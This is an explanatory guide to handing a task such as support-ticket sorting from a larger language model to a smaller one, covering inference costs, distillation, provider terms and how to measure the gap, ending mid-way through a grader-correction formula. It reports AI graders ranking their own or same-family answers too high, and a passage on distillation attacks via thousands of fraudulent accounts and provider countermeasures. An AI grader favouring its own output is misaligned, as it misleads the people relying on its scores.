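# Moving a task from a larger language model to a smaller one: prompting, distillation and checking the result

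## What it means to hand a task from a larger model to a smaller one

Organisations often build a product on the strongest language model they can get, find that it works, and then look for a cheaper model to do the same job. Handing the task over means getting a smaller model to do one particular piece of work, such as sorting messages, summarising articles or checking forms, nearly as well as the larger model does. This is much easier than building a small model that matches a large one at everything.

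A hypothetical company uses a larger model to sort customer support tickets into categories, so that each ticket reaches the right team. It now wants a smaller model to do the sorting.

### How a model produces text, and why size costs money

A language model handles text as tokens, each a word or a fragment of one. The text that a person or program gives it, including any instructions, is the prompt. From the prompt, the model calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. These probabilities are called the next-token distribution. If the prompt contains a ticket complaining of a double charge and an instruction to name the category, the distribution might put most of its weight on "billing", some on "refunds" and almost none on "shipping". Software picks one token from the distribution and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the calculation. Each calculation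 is called a forward pass. *Self-Orchestrating Language Models* (2026) points out that an answer takes one forward pass per token, and that these passes run one after another even when hardware is idle.

A language model calculates its answer using its weights, also called parameters, which are billions of numbers set during training. They stay fixed while the model answers. Most of the choices in moving a task come down to whether to change the model's input, through the prompt, or its weights, through training.

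Weights are also where the cost comes from. For every new token the hardware has to fetch them from memory and multiply with them. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, writes this down for the simplest case, a single chip and short texts:

time per token = max( p × N / B , 2 × N × b / C )

Here N is the number of weights, p the number of bytes per weight, B the number of bytes the chip can read per second, b the number of requests it serves at once, and C the number of arithmetic operations it performs per second. The left-hand term is the time for reading, the right-hand term is the time for arithmetic, and the larger of the two determines the speed. Both grow in proportion to N. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights, occupies 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and the chip must read all of it from memory for each token. The version with 8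 billion weights needs 16 gigabytes.

Serving many customers in one batch lets them share the time taken by each memory read. Once the arithmetic takes as long as the read, a bigger batch makes everyone wait longer without reducing the chip time per token. This minimum time per token also rises with N.

In the 2024 market figures that Erdil cites, the fastest provider on ordinary Nvidia chips served the 8-billion-parameter model at about 400 tokens a second and the 70-billion-parameter model at about 150. The smaller model's price was less than a quarter of the larger one's. The smaller model was less than three times as fast, although the larger one is nearly nine times its size. Providers can speed up a large model by splitting it over several chips, though the chips lose time passing results to one another.

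*SnowballCost* (2026) adds that the hardware must also read a store of intermediate results for the text so far, which grows with every token, and that a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each token, so the hardware doesn't have to read the rest. The running cost of such a model therefore depends mainly on its activated weights rather than its total size.

The usual reason for moving a task to a smaller model is cost, but speed can matter more. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) describes a batch of 500 articles that took 5.4 hours to process, or close to 40 seconds each. A distilled model with under a billion weights, small enough to run on the user's own device, processed the same batch in about seven minutes.

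Privacy is another reason. Support tickets contain names, addresses and account details, and a company that calls a provider's model sends them to the provider's computers. A model with downloadable weights can run on the company's own machines if it is small enough. One good consumer graphics card can hold 16 gigabytes of weights, but not 140. Closed models can't be used this way at any size, because their owners don't release the weights.

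### Knowledge, ability and habit

A smaller model may do worse on a task because it lacks facts, because it can't reason the task through, or because it doesn't do things the way its user wants. In sorting support tickets, for example, it may not recognize the name of an obscure device that determines the category. If a ticket describes a refund that arrived and a replacement part that then failed, the model may not work out which problem is still open. Or it may choose the right category but put it in the middle of a polite paragraph, or guess at a vague message when the company would rather it asked. These last two are failures of habit, which covers format, tone, and when to refuse or ask.

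In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish knowledge from reasoning by how much a model must transform stored information to reach an answer. Recall needs little or no transformation, while reasoning needs intermediate steps such as calculating, comparing or keeping track of a changing state. Most tasks need some of each, so they treat the two as ends of a scale. They ran 16 open models, from 2 billion weights to over 30 billion, on 24 benchmarks. Within a model family, knowledge scores rose with size more reliably than reasoning scores did. In Google's Gemma 3 family, moving up to the 27-billion-weight version brought a large gain in knowledge but only a modest one in reasoning. Models of different sizes also differ in design and training data, so these results don't isolate the effect of size.

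There is good reason to expect it, though. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) divides a model's weights by function into those that store facts, those that carry out procedures such as reasoning and following instructions, and those that handle language. Better training can pack procedures into fewer weights, but facts are much harder to compress. For example, a model can't work out the year a museum opened from other information, and even after narrowing it to about 500 plausible years, the model must still store about nine bits.

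Li wrote 1,400 questions in seven grades of obscurity and put them to 93 open models of known size. Scores rose in line with the logarithm of the number of weights, and size accounted for 91% of the variation. Across 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026, Li found no detectable improvement in these scores among models of the same size. Over the same period, scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions that rely on reasoning, rose by about two percentage points a month at fixed size. A recent small model may therefore reason as well as an older large one but recall no more than older models of its own size.

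The facts a smaller model lacks tend to be those that are less written about. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked every author, title and year. Accuracy rose with the size of the model and with the amount of published work on the topic. In the 16 models that use all their weights for every token (1 billion to 405 billion weights), those two quantities explained 60% of the variation in accuracy. References are a hard test because nearly every detail in them is arbitrary, but the result still implies that a company's smaller model will probably handle common products and places and make mistakes on rare ones.

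In Li's data, the total number of weights in mixture-of-experts models predicted factual recall better than the number activated per token did (67% of the variation against 41%). The compute needed to run such a model depends on the activated weights, so it can use little compute for the amount it recalls, if there is enough memory to hold all of its weights.

Prompting affects a model's ability to some extent. When Wang and colleagues told their 16 models to reason step by step, reasoning scores rose in 14 of them, but knowledge did not change reliably.

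Habits are the easiest thing to move. According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in its first round of training on text, and later training mostly teaches it which form of answer to give. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) makes this measurable by finding the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task when the program may use the model's weights. The program might contain a prompt, a few compressed training examples or a small set of altered weights. The tasks were mathematics, translation and following instructions, and for models of 3 to 32 billion weights, programs as small as 151 kilobytes, about the size of one photograph, were enough for strong results on some of them.

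Critics of the hypothesis had objected that performance on many tasks keeps improving with much further training, which it shouldn't do if the ability were already there. The kilobyte result doesn't answer that objection, because a much longer program can still score better than a short one that scores well. The result also concerns only abilities a model already has. If a smaller model never acquired an ability, there may be no short program that brings it out.

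People can also mistake habit for the other two. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens, much of it from people's conversations with ChatGPT. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. On tests of facts, coding and problem solving, the models did no better than before this training, and some did worse. They had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, and raters without the expertise or time to check the answers mistook that style for accuracy.

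The same experiments gave a more encouraging result for moving a single task. When Gudibande and colleagues trained models on 6,000 examples made to resemble one benchmark of factual questions about Wikipedia subjects, accuracy on that benchmark rose sharply and came close to ChatGPT's. The models are old and weak by present standards, but the difference between copying one behaviour and copying everything matters for the ticket sorter, which has only one task to learn.

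*On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (Tang and Yang, 2026) separates facts from ability more cleanly. Its "facts" were random lookup tables that no rule could reconstruct, and its "skill" was combining lookups in branching sequences. A teacher model trained small models by scoring their attempts. When the teacher had the extra skill, its students reached 79% on branching patterns that neither teacher nor students had seen in training, against under 1% for a control group. When the teacher had extra tables instead, students got 13% of single lookups right. A different training formula restored much of the factual transfer, so part of the limit lies in the method. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026) found that the standard formulas also improved reasoning at the expense of recall in an earlier phase of training.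 *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites several studies in which forcing facts into models made them invent more.

A reasonable starting assumption is that prompting and training transfer habits most easily, ability with more effort, and rare facts least easily. The later sections on instructions and training examine how far this holds.

### Three ways to close the gap, and where distillation came from

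The gap between the two models is the difference in their measured success on the same task and inputs. The lightest way to narrow it is to write better instructions without changing the smaller model, which works best when that model lacks the right habits. The owner can also change the task by putting the needed facts in the prompt, splitting a hard judgement into easier ones, or sending difficult cases elsewhere. This helps when the model lacks knowledge, and in some cases when it lacks ability. The heaviest option is distillation, which trains the smaller model (the student) to reproduce the behaviour of the larger one (the teacher). Its most familiar form is supervised fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on example inputs paired with the desired outputs. The teacher supplies those outputs, and some may be bad. Ba and Caruana observe in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be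 Deep?* that a student that copies its teacher perfectly makes the same mistakes.

Besides distillation, pruning and quantisation can also produce a smaller model. Pruning sets some of an existing model's weights to zero. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, so Llama 3 70B shrinks from 140 gigabytes to 35 at four bits per weight. Both methods require access to the model's weights, which customers of a closed model lack. Distillation instead trains a second model, possibly of a quite different design, and in its simplest form needs only the teacher's answers. A company can easily combine the approaches by distilling into a student and then quantising it.

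Cristian Buciluă, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil practised distillation in 2006 under the name "model compression", which now mostly refers to pruning and quantisation. They ran unlabelled data through a large collection of models, recorded the scores, and trained one small neural network to reproduce them. Ba and Caruana report that the small network was often just as accurate with a thousandth of the parameters. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave the method its present name and an explanation of why it works, which is that a teacher's probabilities for the wrong answers carry information that a bare label leaves out. For example, a picture of a BMW is very unlikely to be mistaken for a garbage truck, but far more likely to be mistaken for that than for a carrot. On handwritten digits, their large network made 67 errors on the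 test set, while a small one made 146 when it learned from the correct labels alone and 74 when it also learned from the large one's probabilities. This method is harder to apply to language models because the teacher has a whole distribution at every token and most outsiders never see it. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, credit Yoon Kim and Alexander Rush with the 2016 solution of training the student on the teacher's text instead of its probabilities. By January 2025 the practice was routine enough that the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model together with six smaller models distilled from it.

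## Deciding whether a smaller model is worth trying, and by which route

The ticket company built its sorter on a strong model and now wants to cut costs. Many teams work in the opposite order, starting with the cheapest model and moving to a stronger one only where it fails. The order affects how much a team knows when it chooses between a cheaper model and a stronger one.

### Start small, start strong, or lower the effort

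Anthropic's *Choosing the right model*, a guide for customers of its Claude models, describes starting with either a smaller or a larger model. In the first approach, a team builds on Haiku 5.5, the cheapest and fastest Claude model, tests it thoroughly, and upgrades only where it finds a specific gap in ability. Anthropic recommends this for prototypes, applications that must respond quickly, and simple, high-volume tasks. In the second, the team builds on the much stronger Opus 5.5, writes its prompts for that model, confirms that the results are good enough, and then looks for savings. Anthropic recommends this for complex reasoning, scientific work, and tasks where accuracy matters more than cost.

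Starting with a small model keeps costs down while a team is still experimenting. The savings can matter a good deal. Fortune (2026) reported that Uber used up its entire 2026 AI budget in four months. If the small model passes, the team also avoids a later migration. But a team that stops at the first model to meet its standard won't learn how much better a stronger one would have done, which can be what it most needs to know when errors are expensive.

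Anthropic's *Claude models explained* recommends the strongest model by default, partly because a weak model's failures are hard to tell from faults in the setup. If a small model sends many tickets to the wrong team, it may be too weak for the job, but two categories may also overlap, the software may cut off long messages, or the test tickets may be mislabelled. If a strong model also fails on those tickets, the setup is more likely to be at fault. A team that tests only the weak model can spend weeks rewriting instructions when the fault is in its own software.

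A second reason to start with the larger model applies to anyone who may want to distil later. In the procedure in OpenAI's fine-tuning guide, the developer improves the prompt until the larger model does very well, saves its answers, and trains a smaller model on those that meet the standard. A team that started with a smaller model has no such answers to train on.

Starting with a strong model has a drawback besides its price. Teams come to rely on things the model does without being told, and a smaller model may then look worse than it is because nobody wrote those requirements down. For a simple task, a sensible compromise is to run both models on the same few hundred inputs in the first week. This costs little and gives the team upper and lower reference points for performance.

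The third option is to keep the model and lower its effort setting, which some models provide for trading quality against time and cost. Much of a reasoning model's output is working that the customer pays for but never sees. In *Amazon Ergo 1.0 for Agents*, the developer Adam Bien found that one step of a job billed him for 4,749 output tokens when the visible answer was about 300. Lower effort mostly cuts this hidden part. According to Anthropic's guide, changing the effort is often better than changing the model. It also leaves the prompts, contract and supplier the same, and takes a minute to reverse.

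Anthropic also argues that a stronger model at low effort often costs less per task than a weaker one, because it needs fewer turns and less thinking to get things right. Anthropic sells both kinds of model, and it notes that the curves it uses to illustrate the point are not drawn from benchmark data. The claim is plausible for long tasks with many steps. Sorting a ticket takes only one call, so a stronger model can't save any turns, and the company sorting the tickets would have to test whether low effort saves enough tokens.

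### What a correctly sorted ticket costs

Cost per acceptable result is a better measure for comparing models than price per token. It is everything the owner spends, including retries, checking and repairs, divided by the number of results that are fit to use. Providers charge by the token, with a higher price for output than for input, but comparing those prices alone is misleading because models use different numbers of tokens for the same job and correcting wrong answers also costs money.

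In the ticket company, a person eventually corrects every misrouted ticket, so all tickets end up in the right place and the measure reduces to a short sum:

cost per ticket = price of the call + error rate × cost of repairing an error

Suppose a call to the larger model costs 3 cents and 8% of its answers are wrong, while a call to the smaller model costs 0.4 cents and 11% of its answers are wrong. Each wrong answer costs 50 cents to repair.

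| | Price of the call | Error rate | Repairs, per ticket | Total per ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model | 3.0 cents | 8% | 4.0 cents | 7.0 cents |
| Smaller model | 0.4 cents | 11% | 5.5 cents | 5.9 cents |

A call to the smaller model is 7.5 times cheaper, but the total cost per sorted ticket is only 16% lower because most of the money in both rows goes to repairs.

Which model has the lower total cost depends on the cost of a repair, r, in cents. The totals are equal when 3 + 0.08r = 0.4 + 0.11r, which gives r = 2.6 / 0.03, or about 87 cents. Above that, the larger model is cheaper. If a support agent costs $30 an hour, or 50 cents a minute, 87 cents covers about a minute and three quarters. So the choice of model could depend on whether an agent takes one minute or two to notice that a ticket is in the wrong queue, read it and send it on. Few companies know how long this takes,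 so it is worth timing a few dozen cases before anyone writes a prompt.

The saving is just as sensitive to the smaller model's error rate. If that rate is 13.2% instead of 11%, the smaller model's total cost reaches 7.0 cents and the saving disappears. The company therefore has to know both error rates to within a percentage point or two, which requires a fair number of test tickets.

The sum also treats all errors alike and assumes that somebody catches each one. A billing question sent to the refunds team takes a minute to redirect, but a report of an overheating battery that sits for three days among the delivery complaints could do far more harm. If the smaller model's extra errors fall mostly on tickets like that, an average repair cost of 50 cents is too low.

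The company can use the same arithmetic to set a target cost for calls to its current, larger model. At 8% errors, repairs cost an average of 4.0 cents per ticket, so the larger model becomes cheaper overall than the smaller one when its own call costs less than 1.9 cents. A lower effort setting might achieve that. Bien gives the list price of Opus 5.5 as $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, so a call with 2,500 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens costs 3 cents. If the lower setting cut the output to 400 tokens and caused no new errors, the call would cost 1.8 cents and each sorted ticket would cost 5.8 cents in total.

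Providers offer other discounts too. SiliconANGLE (2025) listed several on Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models. Prompt caching stores the long, unchanging part of a prompt so that the customer doesn't pay full price for it on every call, which Amazon said saves up to 90%. Batch mode runs requests overnight at half price. At half price, a ticket costs 5.5 cents on the larger model, compared with 5.7 cents on the smaller one, so the larger model is cheaper. An overnight delay is too long for customers waiting for a reply, but a company sorting last year's archive could use batch mode.

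### Payback

Trying a smaller model with a new prompt takes a few days of work. Training one takes more, since somebody has to collect and check examples, run the training and test the result. Suppose a company spends $20,000 on a tuning project and each ticket becomes 1.1 cents cheaper, either because tuning makes the switch possible or because it cuts the smaller model's error rate by a further 2.2 percentage points. The project pays for itself after 20,000 / 0.011 tickets, or about 1.8 million. A company with 5,000 tickets a day gets there in about a year. With 500 a day it takes about ten years, which is too long to justify the project.

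Even a one-year payback period may be too long, because providers retire models. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for the 14 April 2025 version of GPT-4.1 nano and every tuned model built on it. That is about 18 months. A company that tuned the model on its first day would have needed roughly 3,300 tickets a day to recover $20,000 before the shutdown.

Waiting is also an alternative to tuning, because prices fall and small models improve. Next year's cheap model may need only a prompt to do a task that this year's model needs training for. The calculation should therefore assume a short life for the tuned model, perhaps a year, unless the company holds the weights itself.

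### A current pair of models

On 1 December 2026 Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model for coding and office work, and Amazon (2026) published its scores next to those of Opus 5.5. Bedrock charges $1 per million input tokens for Ergo, a quarter of the price for Opus, and $3 per million output tokens, less than a sixth of the price for Opus. Higher scores are better in every row.

| Test | What it covers | Ergo | Opus 5.5 |
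|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | public coding test | 74.2 | 71.3 |
| AutomationBench-AA | public test of professional work | 70.0 | 69.5 |
| GDPval-AA | public test of professional work | 86.2 | 90.8 |
| AI SWE | Amazon's private coding test | 65.4 | 85.3 |
| Terminal-Bench Science | public test of scientific work | 21.3 | 61.2 |
| Ultra Long Horizon | Amazon's private test of very long tasks | 20.5 | 60.1 |

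How Ergo compares with Opus 5.5 depends on the benchmark. Ergo, the cheaper model, is slightly ahead on DeepSWE but 20 points behind on AI SWE, which Amazon drew from real work in its own businesses and kept out of Ergo's training. A buyer who looked only at DeepSWE would miss this gap. Amazon considers private tests like AI SWE the more objective measure of how Ergo will do on customers' problems.

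Ergo averaged $1.41 per task on AI SWE. The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) cites Amazon's cloud division as putting that at a tenth of the cost of Opus 5.5, which makes the Opus figure about $14. If the customer can discard failures at no cost, each passed task costs about $2.20 with Ergo and $16.50 with Opus. If an engineer has to fix each failure, the calculation from the ticket example applies, and the two models cost the same when a repair costs about $64. In many companies that is less than an hour of a software engineer's time, so a model with a tenth of the running cost can still be more expensive overall for work where a failure takes an afternoon to fix.

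Bien's comparison comes from outside Amazon, though it rests on one run of each model. His program turns a podcast transcript into titles, a summary and checked links. Opus 5.5 needed 19 calls and about 22,900 output tokens. Ergo needed 22 calls and about 28,200 output tokens, and its result was 10% shorter. This fits Anthropic's argument that stronger models take fewer turns, but Opus still cost more. Its run cost $1.04, while the Ergo run cost between $0.21 and $0.35, depending on how Amazon bills for stored prompts. Opus returned 32 verified links and Ergo returned 20, so Ergo was two to three times cheaper per verified link, where the price list would suggest a factor of four to seven. Bien wrote that the better work of Opus was worth the extra money for this job, but he also said he would produce his next episodes with Ergo.

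Ergo is a large model, though it is cheap to run. Gillin (2026), in *AWS adds open-weight AI model Ergo for agentic coding and complex workloads*, reports 1.1 trillion weights, of which the model uses 55 billion at a time. At two bytes each, the full set takes up 2.2 terabytes. The company could legally download Ergo and run it on its own premises, keeping its customers' tickets there, but it would need a rack of specialised hardware.

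### Permission to train on the larger model's answers

Unlike prompting a smaller model, distillation raises a new legal question, because it uses one company's product to make another model. The provider's terms determine whether a customer may do that.

Providers generally treat distilling one of their own models into another as ordinary. OpenAI's guide describes collecting answers from GPT-4.1 to train GPT-4.1 mini. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls distillation a legitimate method and notes that the leading labs routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic objects to competitors using Claude's answers to build their models.

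That objection became a public dispute in 2026. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude, in breach of its terms of service and regional restrictions. In September, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), repeated the accusation in a joint advisory and added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies, too, described distillation as a legitimate and useful technique in research, but they objected to the scale, the disguised access and the breach of the American companies' terms.

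Others worry that the reaction will go too far. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, the legal commentator Bahrad Sokhansanj (2026) urged policymakers to ask how much distillation adds to the threat before they restrict models. An industry letter defending open-weight models, summarised in the newsletter *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*, asked policymakers to distinguish techniques like distillation from unlawful extraction.

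A provider's contract may restrict training on its model's outputs even when the student wouldn't compete with Claude or GPT, as with a model that sorts one company's support tickets. The company should read the clause in force when it starts collecting answers, and get the provider's written agreement if the student will come from elsewhere. It can avoid most of this problem by training a student from the same provider on that provider's own tuning service, or by running an open-weight teacher itself, though the teacher's licence may have its own conditions.

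The dispute could also affect honest customers. The agencies recommend that providers watch for new accounts that go straight to maximum usage, and subtly alter the answers given to suspected distillers so that the data is less useful for training. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence of a reduction of around 90 to 99% in the data that distillers harvest. A company that opens a new account and runs 200,000 old tickets through it over a weekend would look rather like the distillers these systems are meant to catch. If the provider degraded its answers, the company would unknowingly train its student on bad data. It is safer to save answers from the account that already does the work, and to have a person check a sample of them before training.

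### Who still offers fine-tuning

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning platform, which was for years the obvious place to tune a small model. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting training jobs from organisations that had never run one, and on 2 July it stopped accepting them from organisations that hadn't used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. From 6 January 2027 even active customers can't start new jobs. Existing tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires the base models they were built on. A company starting now can't use this route, and an active customer has about a month left to update its tuned model.

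Microsoft's Foundry service also tunes OpenAI models, on a different timetable. In February, davevoutila (2026) wrote in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, on Microsoft's blog, that customers could train the GPT-4.1 family and o4-mini until Microsoft retires the base models, and could keep running the tuned versions for a year after that. Only customers who had signed up by the end of March could train GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and those models go offline on 31 March 2027. Foundry's advantage is mainly the extra year. The models are old by now, and a newer small model with a good prompt may well beat them.

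Amazon's Bedrock has offered distillation since at least mid-2025. Amazon also has a separate programme, Nova Forge, for deeper changes to its own Nova models, which the consultancy Caylent priced at $100,000 a year. At 1.1 cents a ticket, the company would need about nine million tickets a year to cover the fee alone. Google's Vertex AI offered supervised tuning of its Gemini models in 2025. In each case the student stays on the provider's computers, and the customer can use it only as long as the provider keeps it running.

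Open-weight models work differently because the customer ends up with the model file. Tinker, a service that Thinking Machines Lab launched in October 2025, falls between the two arrangements. It runs the training on its own hardware, but the customer controls the training steps and can download the result. A team with suitable machines can also do everything itself. Fried (2026), in *Amazon is entering the AI price wars*, names Amazon, Nvidia, Meta, Arcee AI and Reflection among the American suppliers of open-weight models, and some of the strongest open models are Chinese. Licences vary, so the company has to read the licence too. Ergo's licence permits tuning, modification and commercial use without a fee, but a firm that wants to sell access to the model needs a separate agreement with Amazon once its revenue passes $20 million in any 12 months.

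For a task as narrow as ticket sorting, an open-weight model of a few billion weights looks like the better choice for training. Nobody can withdraw it, the tickets needn't leave the company, and the cost of training can be recovered over as long as the categories stay the same. But the company has to host the model and employ somebody who can fix it when it breaks. A company without such a person should probably skip training and get as far as it can by prompting a rented small model.

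### When to stay with the larger model

Low volume rules out training and often means a smaller model isn't worth trying at all. At 500 tickets a day, saving 1.1 cents per ticket comes to about $2,000 a year, which a week of an engineer's time would use up.

Expensive errors count against the smaller model even at high volume, as the 87-cent threshold shows. Unnoticed errors are worse because the company can't estimate their cost. If no person or program checks the answers before they have an effect, the company should either add a check, perhaps by passing doubtful cases to the larger model, or keep the larger model for everything.

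Smaller models are furthest behind on tasks that need long chains of dependent steps or obscure facts. Long chains are the clearest case, judging by the 40-point gap between Ergo and Opus 5.5 on very long tasks. Obscure facts are a problem because factual recall closely follows model size, unless the company can put the facts into the prompt.

A team that can't yet say what a good answer is should also wait. OpenAI's guide tells developers to set up evaluations before tuning, and suggests starting with about 50 well-made examples. If tuning on those makes no difference, it advises rethinking the task or the prompt before adding more data. A team should also wait if its larger model is unreliable, because a student trained on that model's answers will copy its mistakes.

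Finally, the task may change. If the company reorganises its support teams every quarter, the categories change with them. The company can adapt the larger model by editing a paragraph of instructions, but for a tuned student it has to collect new examples, train again and test again, which makes the $20,000 project a recurring expense.

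## Measuring the gap between the two models on the task

The cost calculations above assumed error rates of 8% and 11%. In practice the company has to measure these rates, and small measurement errors matter because the smaller model stops saving money once its error rate is 5.2 percentage points above the larger one's.

### Why a public benchmark won't do

Public test scores help a team decide which smaller models to try, but they don't measure the gap on the team's own task. Ergo beat Opus 5.5 on one coding test and lost badly to it on another, and neither test involves support tickets.

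Sozai's *Picking the right model*, a transcript of a talk by a member of Anthropic's Applied AI team, gives the example of a company's coding agent that must find an obscure detail of a software library on the web and then write code that uses it. That job spans two kinds of benchmark, and the company's code may be in a language that neither covers.

The mix of tasks in a benchmark also depends on who had a reason to write them. *SkillsBench Review*, in the newsletter evaluatingevals, gives the example of a benchmark of 84 tasks that tests whether models do better with skills, which are packages of procedures, examples and code that a model reads when a task calls for them. Contributors earned co-authorship of a paper, which appeals more to academics than to lawyers, and every task had to be one that a program could mark. The benchmark's repository has 17 software engineering tasks, two healthcare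 tasks and no legal ones. Its largest reported gain, 51.9 points in healthcare, is based on those two tasks.

Small differences on leaderboards may be noise. According to *evalci* (2026), a third of the gaps between neighbouring models in one public comparison weren't statistically significant. Anthropic tells customers that having a good evaluation set of their own is the most important step in deciding whether to change models.

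### Collecting the tickets

The company starts by drawing 600 real customer tickets at random from the past few months, because tickets written from memory tend to be shorter and clearer.

Drawing the test tickets from several months also matters. If a payment outage last Tuesday produced 80 tickets, a model that sorts one correctly will probably sort nearly all of them correctly, so they provide much less information than 80 unrelated tickets would. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured this effect on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. Allowing for the grouping tripled the standard error, the usual measure of how far a score may be off by chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. A company that can't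 avoid related tickets should treat each incident as one unit when it calculates uncertainty.

A random sample contains few rare cases, and some of those matter most. Suppose 2% of tickets report an overheating battery. The 600 sampled tickets will include about 12 of them, too few to compare the models reliably on this problem, so the company pulls another 200 such tickets from its archive and scores them separately.

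It also sets aside a few hundred other tickets for trying out prompts, because a ticket that has influenced a prompt's wording or served as a training example can no longer be used to test how the model will do on new tickets.

### Deciding what counts as right

The company should write down the pass criterion before anyone looks at the models' answers. For sorting tickets, an answer passes if it gives the correct category and nothing else. The company has to decide whether either category will do when a ticket fits two. Some tickets are so vague that the right response is to ask the customer a question, so "ask" has to be a permitted answer.

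Then people have to supply the correct answers. Ideally, two people label each ticket without seeing each other's choice or either model's, and a third settles the differences. Labelers can disagree often. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), two researchers compared 400 pairs of model answers and gave the same verdict on only 266. People will agree more often on a ticket's category than on which of two answers is better, but if they often disagree on certain tickets, the categories probably overlap and no model can sort those tickets reliably.

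Using the team that finally dealt with each ticket as the correct label would avoid this work, but it would also count some of the larger model's mistakes as correct answers. A ticket stays where the larger model sent it unless somebody objects, and a busy agent may answer a misrouted one instead of passing it on.

Scoring the smaller model by how often it agrees with the larger one can overstate the gap between them. In the invented results used below, both models are right on 510 of the 600 tickets, only the larger one on 42, only the smaller one on 24, and neither on the remaining 24. The smaller model loses credit for the 24 tickets that only it gets right, and may gain credit for tickets that both get wrong in the same way. Its agreement score is therefore between 85% and 89%. The larger model scores 100% by definition, as would a smaller model that copied all its answers, including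 the errors. The measured gap is 11 to 15 points, but the difference in accuracy is only 3.

Agreement between the models can still reduce the labelling needed. When both models give a ticket the same category, they are both right or both wrong, so the ticket doesn't affect the difference between their error rates. To measure only that difference, people need to label just the 66 to 90 tickets, out of 600, on which the models disagree. The company still needs labels on all 600 if it wants each model's error rate.

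### Choosing a grader and checking it

A grader is the program, person or model that scores an answer. A program is enough when the task is sorting items into categories. OpenAI's *Working with evals* uses the example of a model that must label IT support tickets "Hardware", "Software" or "Other". A person labels each test ticket, and the grader checks whether the model's output matches that label exactly. OpenAI scheduled the platform behind that guide to shut down on 30 November 2026, but the same check takes a few lines of code anywhere.

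Even a simple grading program can give misleading scores. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, scored the same model's answers to a set of school mathematics problems twice, changing only the filter that picks the final answer out of the text. Accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. If the company's grader rejects "Billing." because of the full stop, the company may blame the smaller model for a fault in its own code. Somebody should read a few dozen rejected answers to check for such faults.

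Many teams use a strong model to grade free text, such as a drafted reply, because programs can't score it and people are slow. Recent measurements give good reason to be careful with this.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answer 620 questions that practising doctors had asked. Each model then ranked all eight answers, with the names hidden and the order shuffled. For every answer, the researchers compared the rank from the model that wrote it with the average rank from the other seven. Because both ranks are for the same answer, a model that writes better answers doesn't look biased. All eight models ranked their own answers too high, by 1.22 places on average and by nearly three places for GPT-5.6 Sol. Showing the names changed the bias by less than a tenth of a place, which points to style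 rather than recognition of a name. A doubling in answer length went with a gain of 1.31 places. The doctors' review of the answers was unfinished, so the experiment can't show which models' rankings were closest to expert opinion.

Graders also favour text from other models in their own family. Awuni and colleagues tested four families of open models and never let a model grade its own text. Graders still gave answers from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than graders from other families gave the same answers. Much of this effect was associated with graders' tendency to favour text they found easier to predict. Presentation order had an even larger effect, and swapping which answer came first reversed 55.4% of the verdicts.

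Precise criteria only partly prevent graders from favoring their own answers. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) gave graders lists of pass-or-fail checks that a program could verify, such as "no commas". Some graders were over 50% more likely to pass a failing answer if it was their own. On a set of medical conversations with more subjective checks, the bias shifted scores by up to 10 points. A majority vote of five graders from different model families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

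If the larger model grades its own answers against those of a smaller model from another developer, it will probably make the gap look too wide. If the smaller model was distilled from the larger one, the bias may instead make the gap look too narrow. Pombal and colleagues cite work in which graders favoured models trained on text that the grader had generated. Using a grader from a third model family avoids the most obvious problem. In head-to-head comparisons, the grader should see every pair of answers in both orders.

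Whichever grader the company picks, people should check it on a sample of answers. Two numbers describe the result. The sensitivity, q₁, is the share of right answers that the grader passes, and the specificity, q₀, is the share of wrong answers that it fails. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to recover the true accuracy from the share of answers that the grader passed:

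true accuracy = (share passed + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

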